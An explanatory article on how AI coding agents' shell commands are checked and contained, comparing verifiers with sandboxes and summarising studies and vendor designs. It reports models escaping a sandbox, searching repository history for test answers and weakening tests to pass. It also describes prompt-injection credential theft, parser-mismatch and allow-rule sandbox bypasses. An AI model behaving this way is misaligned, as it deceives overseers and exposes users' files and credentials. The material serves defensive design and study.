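# Running commands written by AI agents in containers and restricted CI jobs, and why a verifier is not a sandbox

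## How an agent's command becomes a running program

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands and file edits the model proposes. Developers use such agents to repair bugs, write tests and update dependencies on their own laptops, company servers and the machines that build and test code automatically. Most of this work is running existing tools and reading their output, so the agent needs a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found the same four abilities (reading, searching, editing and executing) in every agent that lets the model choose the next step. The smallest of them does everything through a single tool, a shell.

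Unless something limits them, these commands run with the full permissions of the person who started the agent. The two kinds of control in use are verifiers and sandboxes. A verifier, such as a rule list, a parser, a second model, a person or a test suite, inspects a command before it runs or its result afterwards, and returns a verdict. A sandbox limits, from outside the program, which files, network connections and other resources the program can reach while it runs, whatever the verdict was. The two are easy to confuse because both stand between the model and the machine.

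In the example used throughout, a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a JavaScript project. The agent reads the test and the function it covers, changes a line, and proposes to run `npm test`. npm is the standard package manager for Node.js, the usual environment for running JavaScript outside a browser. Developers normally run a project's tests with `npm test`, so few would hesitate to approve it.

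### From text to process

The model requests commands, and the agent software runs them. In the interface that the AI company Anthropic offers for its Claude models, a reply that requests a command contains the name of a tool and a set of arguments. Here the tool is the shell and the argument is the string `npm test`. The software extracts the string, executes it and includes the output in its next request to the model, so the model reads whatever the tests print. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the software repeats this loop for as long as the replies contain tool requests. Every shell command the model requests on the developer's machine therefore passes through ordinary program code before it runs, and that code is the natural place for a check.

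The agent software then decides what to do with the string. It may check the string against an allowlist of permitted commands, and refuse anything else or escalate it to a person or a stricter reviewer. Or it may ask the user or another model whether to run the command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to a University of Vermont user guide. In the versions that Rombaut examined, Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode relied on permission rules or a supervising user and ran commands in the local shell without isolation, while five other agents ran them in a container. A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own view of files, processes and network.

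If the command is allowed, the software starts a shell and passes it the string. The shell splits the string into a program name and an argument, finds `npm` in one of the directories on its search path, and asks the kernel to run it. The kernel is the core of the operating system and carries out every file and network request a program makes. A request to the kernel is called a system call, and starting a program on Linux typically takes two. Fork copies the calling process, then execve replaces the program in the copy with a new one.

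The copy inherits its parent's user and group IDs and normally keeps them when it changes program. A few programs, such as `sudo`, carry a marker that makes the kernel start them under the file owner's ID instead, which is how an ordinary user gains administrator rights. According to Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, these IDs affect which files the process may open, which other processes it may send signals to, what scheduling priority it may claim and which resource limits apply. They don't show who composed the command, so a process that a model suggested has the same permissions as one the developer typed. The copy also inherits its parent's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys.

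npm now starts processes of its own. It opens `package.json`, the project's configuration file, and looks for a section named "scripts". It runs the entry `pretest` if there is one, then `test`, then `posttest`, and, according to npm's *scripts*, passes each line to a fresh shell: `/bin/sh` on Unix-like systems, `cmd.exe` on Windows. For these scripts npm also adds the project's own folder of installed programs to the search path, so that a word like `jest` in the test script starts a test runner that arrived with the project's dependencies. The test runner loads the test files, which are programs too, and they may start a database, a browser or a compiler. All of these normally run under the developer's user ID. The exception is a small one: when npm runs as root, the administrator account, it gives scripts the ID of whoever owns the working directory.

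| Stage | What happens with `npm test` | Which control can act |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | The reply names the shell tool and the string | None yet; nothing has run |
| Decision | The agent software accepts, refuses or escalates the string | Verifier: rules, a person or a model |
| Start | A shell starts and launches npm | Sandbox, which must already be in place |
| Run | npm starts shells, the test runner and whatever the tests call | Sandbox, on each process |
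| Result | Output, an exit code and perhaps changed files come back | Verifier: the test result or a review of the changes |

### What the two words stand for

`npm test` is a name for a command defined in the project's configuration, which the agent can edit. The agent can also edit the tests, the code under test and, unless something prevents it, the installed dependencies. The same string may therefore start a different program five minutes later. That change can be legitimate, since a proper repair sometimes requires a new option in the test script. But if a developer told the agent software to allow `npm test` for the rest of the session, that approval still applies after the name refers to something different.

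npm has a setting, `ignore-scripts`, that looks like a remedy. It does little here. With the setting on, npm still runs the test script itself when someone calls `npm test`, and drops only the scripts attached before and after it. Nor is testing the only routine command with this property. `npm install` triggers scripts before and after installation, and `make`, the build tool common in older projects, takes its commands from a file in the repository.

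The test suite in this example is also a verifier. Its result is an exit code, zero for success and anything else for failure. The agent can produce a zero by correcting the function, weakening the test, or changing what the test script runs, and the exit code does not show which of these it did.

### Verdict and reach

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes how Claude Code separates permission checks from sandboxing. Claude Code checks the command string against permission rules before running it, and one mode also uses a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe). The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process and its children, so the limit holds even when an approved command does more than its name suggests. OpenAI describes the same division in its agent, Codex, where the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically do and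 the approval policy determines when Codex has to stop and ask. Test runners and package managers that Codex starts inherit the sandbox's limits, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

The controls overlap little, as two possible accidents in the running example show. If the test script tries to add a line to the developer's shell startup file, a verifier that approved the string `npm test` has already finished its check. Claude Code's sandbox, if it is on, blocks the write, because by default commands can write only inside the working directory. If the agent instead deletes the failing test rather than fixing it, the sandbox allows the deletion because the file is in the workspace, the directory (usually a copy of a repository) where the agent is meant to work. A person or program has to review the change to catch it.

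Sandboxes also differ in how much they restrict. Claude Code's default sandbox pre-approves no network destinations, but it lets commands read almost the whole disk, including the files where developers keep cloud credentials and login keys. Anyone judging a setup therefore needs to know which files and network destinations its commands can access.

Some products let a command run without the sandbox, which leaves the verifier as the only control on that command. Claude Code's main process, for example, runs outside the sandbox and decides for each command whether to apply it. If the sandbox's restrictions make a command fail, the agent may propose running it again without them, and the user must approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that a tired user's approval or a persuasive planted instruction can cause the main process to run a command without the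 sandbox. Administrators can disable this exception.

Some actions bypass the path described above. Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool is not a shell command, and the University of Vermont warns that the operating-system sandbox does not cover it, so permission rules must restrict it instead. Agents also run hooks, which are commands that a settings file attaches to certain events, and these often run outside any sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a newly opened project before the user had agreed to trust it. In the most direct case, a hook in the repository's settings ran at startup, before the model had produced any output. Anthropic fixed all three by having Claude Code read project settings only after the user agrees to trust the project.

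### Where harm comes from

Anthropic's engineers sort the risks by origin: the user, the model, or an outsider.

Malicious users can cause damage, but so can careless ones. People run destructive commands that they do not understand, or tell the agent to get around a check that annoys them. For example, an agent told "Make the tests pass, I don't care how" could comply in several bad ways.

The model may misread the situation or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. These anecdotes don't show how often such behavior occurs, but they support the engineers' argument that better models alone will not solve the problem. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it is also better at finding a route that nobody thought to forbid.

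Outsiders attack mainly through prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a file, web page, issue or message and follows it as an instruction. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team (specialists who attack systems to test them), treats indirect prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents. The attacker may plant the text in a repository, a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the project's recorded history, a file of standing instructions for agents, or the reply of an external tool. In the running example, it could be a comment in the failing test or a line in the test output.

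The instructions can also come through the user. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee asking for help with a task and included a prompt to paste. The prompt's steps looked routine, but one was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. All the attempts used the same prompt, so the result is little guide to injection in general, where defences that look for suspicious content do much better. The case is hard to classify because a stranger wrote the instructions, a careless user delivered them, and the model carried them out. Checking whether the actions matched the user's wishes would not have exposed the theft, because the user had supplied the instructions. Limits on file and network access would have stopped it, whoever was at fault.

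An outsider can get hostile code to run without involving the model, by putting it in a dependency or a pull request. The code runs as soon as somebody runs the tests, as it did before agents existed. Anthropic's engineers therefore count two risks in every outside resource, the code it may execute and the instructions it may carry, and point out that the usual audit of versions and signatures covers only the code.

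What a harmful command can damage falls under four heads.

- Files are the most obvious. Beyond the repository, a process can alter anything its user can write to, and a changed startup file runs again each time a shell opens, long after the command that changed it has ended.
- Credentials include login keys, cloud access keys and the tokens that projects keep in local configuration files. A process needs only to read one for the damage to begin.
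- Other systems come within reach through the network. A process can send source code out, or use stolen credentials to sign in to servers and databases that the developer never meant to involve.
- Shared computing resources suffer from accidents as much as from attacks. A test that keeps starting processes or filling memory can starve everything else on the machine, and on a server with many customers a failure of isolation exposes them to one another.

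### The same command in continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing code automatically whenever it changes. A CI job is one such automated task, started by an event in a repository, such as a new commit or pull request. A file in the repository lists the job's steps, many of them shell commands such as `npm test`, and a machine called the runner executes them. GitHub's hosted service supplies a new virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel) for each run. Organisations can also connect their own runners, but are then responsible for cleaning up between jobs. At the start of each job, GitHub creates a job token, a credential that lets the job act on its own repository only. The token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. When an agent runs in a CI job, there may be nobody present to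 approve its commands, the model may be given text from a stranger's pull request, and the processes the job starts may be able to access the job token.

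## What inspecting a command can and cannot establish

When a CI job has nobody present to approve commands, written rules often determine which ones run. Developers use the same rules on their laptops to avoid answering a prompt for every `ls`. The rules range from a short list of forbidden words to a full parser, but they use much the same evidence, which is the text of the command and sometimes the files it names. People and models who review commands also start from that text, although they make different mistakes.

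### From matching text to building a tree

The command `grep -rn "TODO; later" src | head` harmlessly searches the files under `src` for a phrase and prints the first ten lines of results.

The simplest verifiers match patterns against the command's characters. One rule might allow anything that begins with `grep`, and another might refuse anything that contains a semicolon. The first allows this command without checking the rest of it. The second refuses it because plain pattern matching ignores the quotation marks that make the semicolon part of the search phrase.

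Splitting the text into words is better. A verifier that follows the shell's quoting rules treats `TODO; later` as one word and can check the program name and each option against a list. But a sequence of words doesn't show the command's structure, so the verifier needs extra rules to recognize that the vertical bar starts a second program, `head`, and still more to handle loops, conditions and nested commands.

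A syntax tree represents that nesting directly. The parser turns the example into a pipeline of two commands, each with a program name and its arguments. The verifier can then check every command in the tree against its rules. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) examined eight coding agents and found that six build a tree. Roo Code splits the command into words, and Cline relies on patterns and tokens.

zkit's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes a small checker of the tree-building kind. It reduces the tree to a set of risk codes, such as "changes directory" or "redirects output". It refuses commands that change directory, write their output to a real file or fail to parse, and it returns the reason so that the model can choose another tool. A stricter mode, for agents that may run tests but not edit, also works out which files a command would create or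 destroy. zkit's developer calls the checker static analysis and says outright that it is no sandbox, because it cannot follow a command that the shell assembles from a string while running.

A syntax tree contains the names `grep` and `head` but no information about what either program does, so a verifier needs that information from somewhere else.

### The same text, read twice

In the usual design, the verifier parses the command string, approves it, and passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. All eight products in Li's study worked this way. The approval is reliable only if the verifier and the shell interpret the string the same way.

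Some mismatch between what a verifier checks and what actually runs is unavoidable, because the shell rewrites words before it runs a command. It replaces `*.txt` with the names of matching files and `$HOME` with a directory, and it inserts the output of nested commands. In `ls *.txt`, a verifier that reads only the text checks one argument, while `ls` may receive four hundred. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), which defines the shell's behaviour mathematically, describes this word expansion as both powerful and dangerous. Its example of the danger is a script for Steam, the games store, in which a misunderstood expansion wiped hard drives with no attacker involved.

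Other disagreements are bugs. Li traced one to tree-sitter-bash, a parser library that several products share. For a certain kind of two-line input, the library treated the second command as part of the first command's arguments, so Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI checked one command while Bash ran two. Explicit deny rules didn't help, because the tools never checked the second command against them.

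Software between the verifier and the shell can also change the text of a command. *QuoteBench* (2026) collects 56 tasks in which quoting or escaping goes wrong between the model and the shell. Escaping the text properly or writing it to a temporary script each removed the damage completely. But either fix has to be applied at the final step, when the text is passed to the shell, and the people who write the verifier may not control that step.

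The checker in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses Bash to test whether a command is well formed, looks for the program on the machine, and compares the options with the program's help text. On a set of 9,930 commands, the first two checks alone caught half of the invalid ones and rejected no valid ones. These checks are useful against a model's typing mistakes, but they don't detect harm, because a command that deletes a repository can be well formed.

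*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes that a verifier read each command twice, because approval requires an exact reading and refusal a broad one. The verifier approves a command only if it fits a small, fully understood grammar. It refuses a command if a deny rule matches a loose reading, which is meant to catch anything that might be dangerous. All other commands go to a person. Joshi expects this to produce more prompts for odd but harmless commands, and reports that Crewroom, the author's own agent software, does not yet meet the rule.

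### When an allowed program runs other code

For `npm test`, even a perfect parser finds only a program name and one argument, because the commands it runs are in the project's files. More generally, NVIDIA's red team says that software that intercepts commands can't monitor or control what happens once a subprocess takes over. NVIDIA therefore relies mainly on operating-system limits and treats lists of permitted commands as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

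The extra code needn't come from an attacker. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes an agent doing a routine refactoring with no hostile text in its context. The agent issued exactly the command its user had approved earlier, but hooks in the repository made the command do more than the user had agreed to.

Ordinary inspection tools can also have side effects. A common utility for removing duplicate lines writes its result to the second file named in the command, if there is one. Other tools accept an option that names an output file or a helper program to run. Li built 55 test cases from such tools, all of which were on the list of permitted read-only programs. Continue's checker allowed 9 and Mistral Vibe's allowed 20, despite 15 hand-written guards for particular programs. The other six allowed between 39 and 47. The checkers parsed every word of these commands as Bash does, so better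 parsing would not have helped.

A verifier can include a description of what `head` does with each option, because that behaviour is documented and rarely changes, but it can't include one for `npm test`, which runs whatever test script the project defines.

### When something changes after the check

A verdict on a command applies to the machine as it was when the check ran. If a developer approves `npm test` and then switches the project to another branch before the command starts, the same string runs the other branch's tests. Similarly, if another version of Node.js moves to the front of the search path, `npm` refers to a different program. Security engineers call this class of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use.

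Fingerprinting the approved file catches some of these changes but misses many. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) examined deployments, releases and policy runs that read other files in a repository. In 296 of 542 commits, the approved file stayed the same while other files the run read changed. Asking an agent to list those files was unreliable, since the answers for one task named five different sets of files.

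There is little evidence about agents in particular. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on the subject, one of them about web browsers. The other, *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), built 66 user tasks around the problem and tested three defenses: rewriting the prompt, monitoring files for changes, and merging the check and the action into a single tool call. Together, they reduced the share of executed runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

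A stricter remedy is to tie each approval to the exact action approved. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that issues a single-use permit for an action. The permit records the full list of arguments, each file's identity on disk and a digest of the content, so a replayed or altered request fails. This works only for files listed in the permit, and a test suite may load hundreds that nobody listed, some of which may not exist until the tests create them.

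### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more thorough verifier could read `package.json` to see what `npm test` runs, and then read the test files. But test files are programs, and there are mathematical limits to what any verifier can establish about programs in general.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property. "Deletes a file at some point" is one such property. *Implementing and Executing Static Analysis Using LLVM and CodeChecker* (2024) paraphrases Rice's theorem as "all interesting questions about program behaviour are undecidable".

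No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. For any program P, we can write a second program that simulates P without touching real files, then deletes a scratch file if the simulation ends. The second program deletes a file exactly when P stops. A checker that could always predict deletion could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

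Strictly, the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A laptop has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to search.

A verifier can be safe despite the theorem, which concerns procedures that must answer yes or no for every program. A verifier can instead answer "cannot tell" and refuse the command. If it allows only commands it can show to be harmless, and its knowledge of the permitted programs is correct, nothing harmful gets through. It will also refuse some harmless commands, which makes it less useful. The theorem guarantees that, for arbitrary programs, no amount of work on the verifier will eliminate all of these refusals.

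Jing's gate takes this approach. If a command contains a pipeline, a nested command or another construct that the gate cannot list in advance, the gate marks the action as undecidable. It matched the expected decision on all 61 cases in a fixed table. In a separate test of 65 payloads, 25 had effects outside their permitted area without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked no harmless payload. Both test sets are small and come from the gate's own developer. Jing also lists what the gate cannot do, including carrying information from one statement to the next and detecting effects outside the file system, such as network connections.

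Refusing too many commands can defeat a verifier's purpose. Joshi warns that a noisy rule about redirected output trains people to click yes. The number of harmless commands a careful verifier has to refuse therefore matters in practice, and it has been measured for one set of commands.

### ParseGap and ShellPlan

Li's ParseGap compares a verifier's decisions with what the commands do when run. It gives each command to a product's unmodified verifier and also runs it under Bash 5.2 in a container with no network. Monitors record every program that starts and every lasting file change in the workspace and selected places outside it. ParseGap counts a violation if the verifier allowed the command and the recorded effects break a reference policy. The attack suites contain 4,174 cases with a forbidden effect, and Li traced the failures in the eight products to 17 separate causes.

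One cause is that the verdict on a command could disable the sandbox. In Codex CLI 0.171.0, if every part of a command matched an allow rule, the software ran the command without the read-only sandbox that the user had selected. The sandbox on its own prevented lasting changes in all 55 inspection-tool cases, but with the allow rules in place, 39 of them bypassed it. A developer who added a rule to reduce prompts had little reason to expect this, because OpenAI presents approvals and sandboxing as separate settings. Li reported the flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026, so later versions may behave differently.

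Live trials with two models produced the forbidden effect in all 16 pairings of agent and model. Because the prompts asked for the test commands directly, the trials show that the failures occur in the complete products but don't measure how often they would occur in ordinary work.

ShellPlan, Li's proposed repair, accepts a limited part of Bash and translates each command once into a plan. It then checks every program in the plan against an allowlist and against a description of the options and file names that the program may take. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs itself, without a shell, so the command is not interpreted a second time. It never changes the sandbox settings. The program descriptions proved essential, because an earlier prototype without them still allowed 32 of the 55 inspection-tool cases.

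Li compared the checkers on 161 commands that only read and 316 that do more. A good checker has low numbers in both columns.

| Checker | Read-only commands escalated (of 161) | Other commands wrongly allowed (of 316) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 |
| ShellPlan | 12 | 0 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 |
| Codex CLI | 37 | 2 |

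Every vendor checker in the table that escalated fewer than 4% of the read-only commands wrongly allowed between 12 and 53 of the commands that were not read-only. The strictest products allowed only 2 of these, but they interrupted the user two or three times as often as ShellPlan. Cline is not in the table because its check expressed a different policy. It escalated nothing and allowed 219 commands that were not read-only.

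These results are good but narrower than they seem. A score of 0 out of 316 is compatible with a true error rate of about 1%, even if the commands were a random sample of real ones. Li also removed 23 of the 184 original read-only candidates because they could not run on their own or used options found only on macOS. With those included, ShellPlan escalated 19 of 184, or about 10%.

The policy forbids only writing files and starting unlisted programs, so a command can read a private file outside the workspace or exhaust the machine's memory without violating it. Li's proof also assumes that inherited environment variables and programs installed outside the workspace are trustworthy.

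For anyone repairing tests, the most important exclusions from the proof are npm, pytest (the usual test runner for Python) and make. ShellPlan can allow these programs if the user's policy does, but it cannot limit what they do once they are running. When Li replayed recorded agent sessions under a policy that permitted pytest, 44 of the 398 allowed commands had forbidden effects, all caused by pytest. A developer who allows `npm test` in ShellPlan still needs to run it in a sandbox.

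How much refusals hinder an agent also depends heavily on how it writes commands. In recorded sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps. In 12 sessions by another agent, OpenHands, it allowed none of 108, because OpenHands began every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan does not handle. Six stronger models completed all 36 standard development tasks with the gate, as they had without it. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40 harmless tasks with the gate, down from 33 without it.

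Li designed both the measurement and the tool that does best on it, which is a reason for some caution. Li set the plan for the tests on recorded sessions before running them, which reduces this concern, but nobody else has yet repeated the comparison.

### CARE: scoring what the rules recognise

Another approach is to estimate how dangerous a command looks and block any command above a set threshold. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several simple checks to make this estimate, and passes only the doubtful commands to a language model.

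CARE first puts the command into a standard form by removing wrappers and undoing light disguises. It then gives four scores between 0 and 1: for the kind of program, the sensitivity of the paths, matches with a bank of 139 known dangerous patterns, and the structure of the command. The total is

0.3 × program + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure.

CARE lets a command run if its total score is below 0.15 and blocks it if the score is 0.35 or higher. For scores in between, CARE blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough, and otherwise sends it to the model. For example, a command that scores 0.6 for its program and 0 for everything else has a total score of 0.18 and goes to the model.

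On 549 test commands, CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous ones (75.91%) and blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones (0.91%). The average check took 2.32 milliseconds, because the model had to judge only 23 commands. As with ShellPlan, knowing what programs do contributed far more than parsing the command more precisely. Removing that knowledge reduced detection from about 76% to 42%, while removing the syntax tree reduced it by less than three percentage points.

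When dangerous commands are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands are dangerous, CARE catches about 76 of the 100 dangerous ones in every 10,000, misses 24, and blocks about 90 harmless ones. More than half of its alarms would be false. Lowering the first threshold to 0.10 raises detection to almost 97%, but then the rules alone block 23% of safe commands.

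One layer can also weaken another. In a further test, a model wrote 600 attack commands, and about 75% of them succeeded in a container with no guard. With CARE's fixed rules alone, which block every doubtful command, 37% succeeded. Adding the model as a judge raised this to 52.5%, because it approved some commands that the rules had flagged. The model was judging attacks it had written itself, which may explain part of the increase.

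CARE differs from ShellPlan mainly in how it treats unfamiliar commands. A command that matches nothing in CARE's lists can score low and run, whereas ShellPlan escalates it. CARE therefore suits a job where most commands are benign and interruptions are very disruptive, as long as something else limits the commands it misses. Liu and colleagues describe CARE as partial risk reduction that does not replace a sandbox.

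### Anderson's standard

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson set out a computer security standard for components that decide what a program may do. He described a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or other resources. A mechanism that implements one must always be invoked, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

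Command verifiers fall furthest short of the requirement that they always be invoked. A verifier runs once for `npm test`, but the shells, test runners and helper programs that follow make many requests to the kernel, none of which go through the verifier. Some actions never reach it at all. Li found that Codex, while starting up and before the model's first turn, called git in a way that ran a program chosen by the repository's own settings. ShellPlan did not check that call because it checked only commands that the model issued.

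How well the rules resist tampering depends on where they are stored. If they are in a project file, anyone who can edit the project can relax them, possibly including the agent. Joshi would apply a project's permissive rules only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. NVIDIA wants the software to block every change an agent tries to make to its own configuration files, without giving the user the option to approve it.

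Shell syntax is difficult to analyze completely. Successive audits of ShellPlan, a deliberately restricted design, found eight security defects in the first version, six in the second, and one remaining edge case in the version that Li evaluated. Jing tested a gate by introducing 50 deliberate faults. Its tests detected 46, and three of the four misses exposed gaps in the tests.

Limits enforced by the kernel satisfy the first requirement much better, since every process must go through the kernel to open a file. They do worse on size, because the Linux kernel is far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson wanted. For code like a test suite, kernel enforcement is still the better choice, because a check on every request can stop an action that nobody predicted.

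### Verifiers that do contain code

Web browsers and the Linux kernel appear to be counterexamples, because they inspect programs from strangers and then run them with reasonable confidence that the programs will stay within bounds. If inspection works there, perhaps shell commands only need a better verifier.

WebAssembly is a compact program format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Before running a WebAssembly module, the browser checks that every instruction receives the right type of data and that jumps go only to permitted places. This validation doesn't have to establish which memory addresses the module will use, because the runtime stops the module if it reaches beyond its own memory. The module can open a file or a network connection only through functions that the surrounding program provides.

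The eBPF verifier checks small programs that users load into the Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. It follows the possible paths through a program and tracks the values each register could hold. It rejects any program if it cannot establish that every memory access is valid and that the program will finish, and this excludes many harmless programs. Accepted programs can call only a fixed set of kernel functions. Even so, researchers have found bugs in the verifier that let an accepted program corrupt kernel memory, and many Linux distributions now allow only administrators to load eBPF programs.

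In software fault isolation, which Robert Wahbe and colleagues introduced in 1993, a tool inserts instructions into machine code to keep every write and jump inside an assigned region of memory. A small verifier then confirms that none of these instructions is missing. With proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, the supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the host's policy. The host only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

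None of these methods contradicts Rice's theorem, because each rejects programs that it cannot establish to be safe. They have two advantages over a shell verifier. First, each restricts the form of the program or requires a proof in a restricted form, so a machine can check the relevant property. Second, the host executes the same code that passed the check, in an environment that keeps the check valid. For example, WebAssembly's runtime enforces the memory boundary, and the guards in fault-isolated code run each time the program writes to memory.

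Shell commands have neither advantage. The language is permissive, and most of what a command does happens in other programs, which can be written in any language and make any system call the user's account permits. An ordinary shell does not enforce any part of the verdict. ShellPlan partly addresses these problems by restricting the language and running the plan it checked, but its guarantee covers only about 20 utilities, whose behaviour Li describes in advance. To extend the same assurance to `npm test`, a team would need a sandbox, meaning a runtime that controls every access to files and the network by Node.js, the test runner and everything they start.

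## Approval by people, by models and by trial run

Even a careful checker such as ShellPlan escalates some harmless commands, which a person or another system then has to approve or reject. Agent products first asked the user to decide. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered a second model as the reviewer, and some research prototypes run the command first and then approve or reject it based on its effects.

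### A person who clicks approve

A developer reviewing a command knows what she asked for, and no rule contains that information. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely and asked the user to approve every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers, who can read shell commands. Its telemetry later showed that users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and its engineers concluded that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each, which is known as approval fatigue.

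A 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since an attentive reviewer would also approve most commands if most were harmless. Newer figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest inattention more strongly, because users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People evidently do object when they see a description of the work, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous.

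Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a prepared environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while a classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

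The testers had none of their own code or credentials at risk, so a developer protecting her own production keys may do considerably better. Anthropic also sells the classifier that performed best. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points in a session. Still, even a large improvement on the 13.6% catch rate would leave many dangerous commands approved.

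Reading an approval prompt carefully helps only if the prompt contains the information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever the script contains. Public complaints aren't a random sample, so these counts show ways that approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

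Many users remove the approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules permitted any Python or Node.js program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent slowly drifts off course, but not when a harmful command finishes in a second.

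### A classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code's alternative is auto mode, in which a model decides on the user's behalf. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on several plans that August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A repository's settings cannot turn it on, so a project's author cannot choose how the agent's commands are reviewed.

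Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of checks. Read-only tools go ahead, and so do edits inside the project, because version control makes them easy to review. Shell commands go to the classifier unless a narrow allow rule covers them. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one allowing every script started through a package manager.

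The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or tool output, which could contain planted instructions. A separate check scans that output for prompt injection and warns the agent. Restricting the classifier's input makes it harder to manipulate but gives it less information about the project. In the running example, the input includes the agent's edit to the test script, because the edit was a tool request, but wouldn't include a script that was already in the repository.

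A quick first pass answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second pass, in which the model reasons before it answers. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% and the full process 0.4%. The second pass also lets more dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's test on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the first pass missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

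Seventeen percent of 52 is only about nine actions, so the estimate is imprecise. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, though. It included only actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

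Later tests were more favourable. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with permission checks off, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks and the test is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

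When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason so it can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user. If the session has no user, as in a CI job, Claude Code ends the process.

### A reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

The reviewer in Codex has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, commands that the sandbox already permits run without review. A separate Codex agent judges only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as running a command outside the sandbox, opening a blocked network connection or editing files outside the permitted directories. Auto-review does not change the sandbox's limits.

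This reviewer can read tool output and occasionally makes read-only checks. It therefore has more information about the project than auto mode's classifier does, but planted text can reach it more easily.

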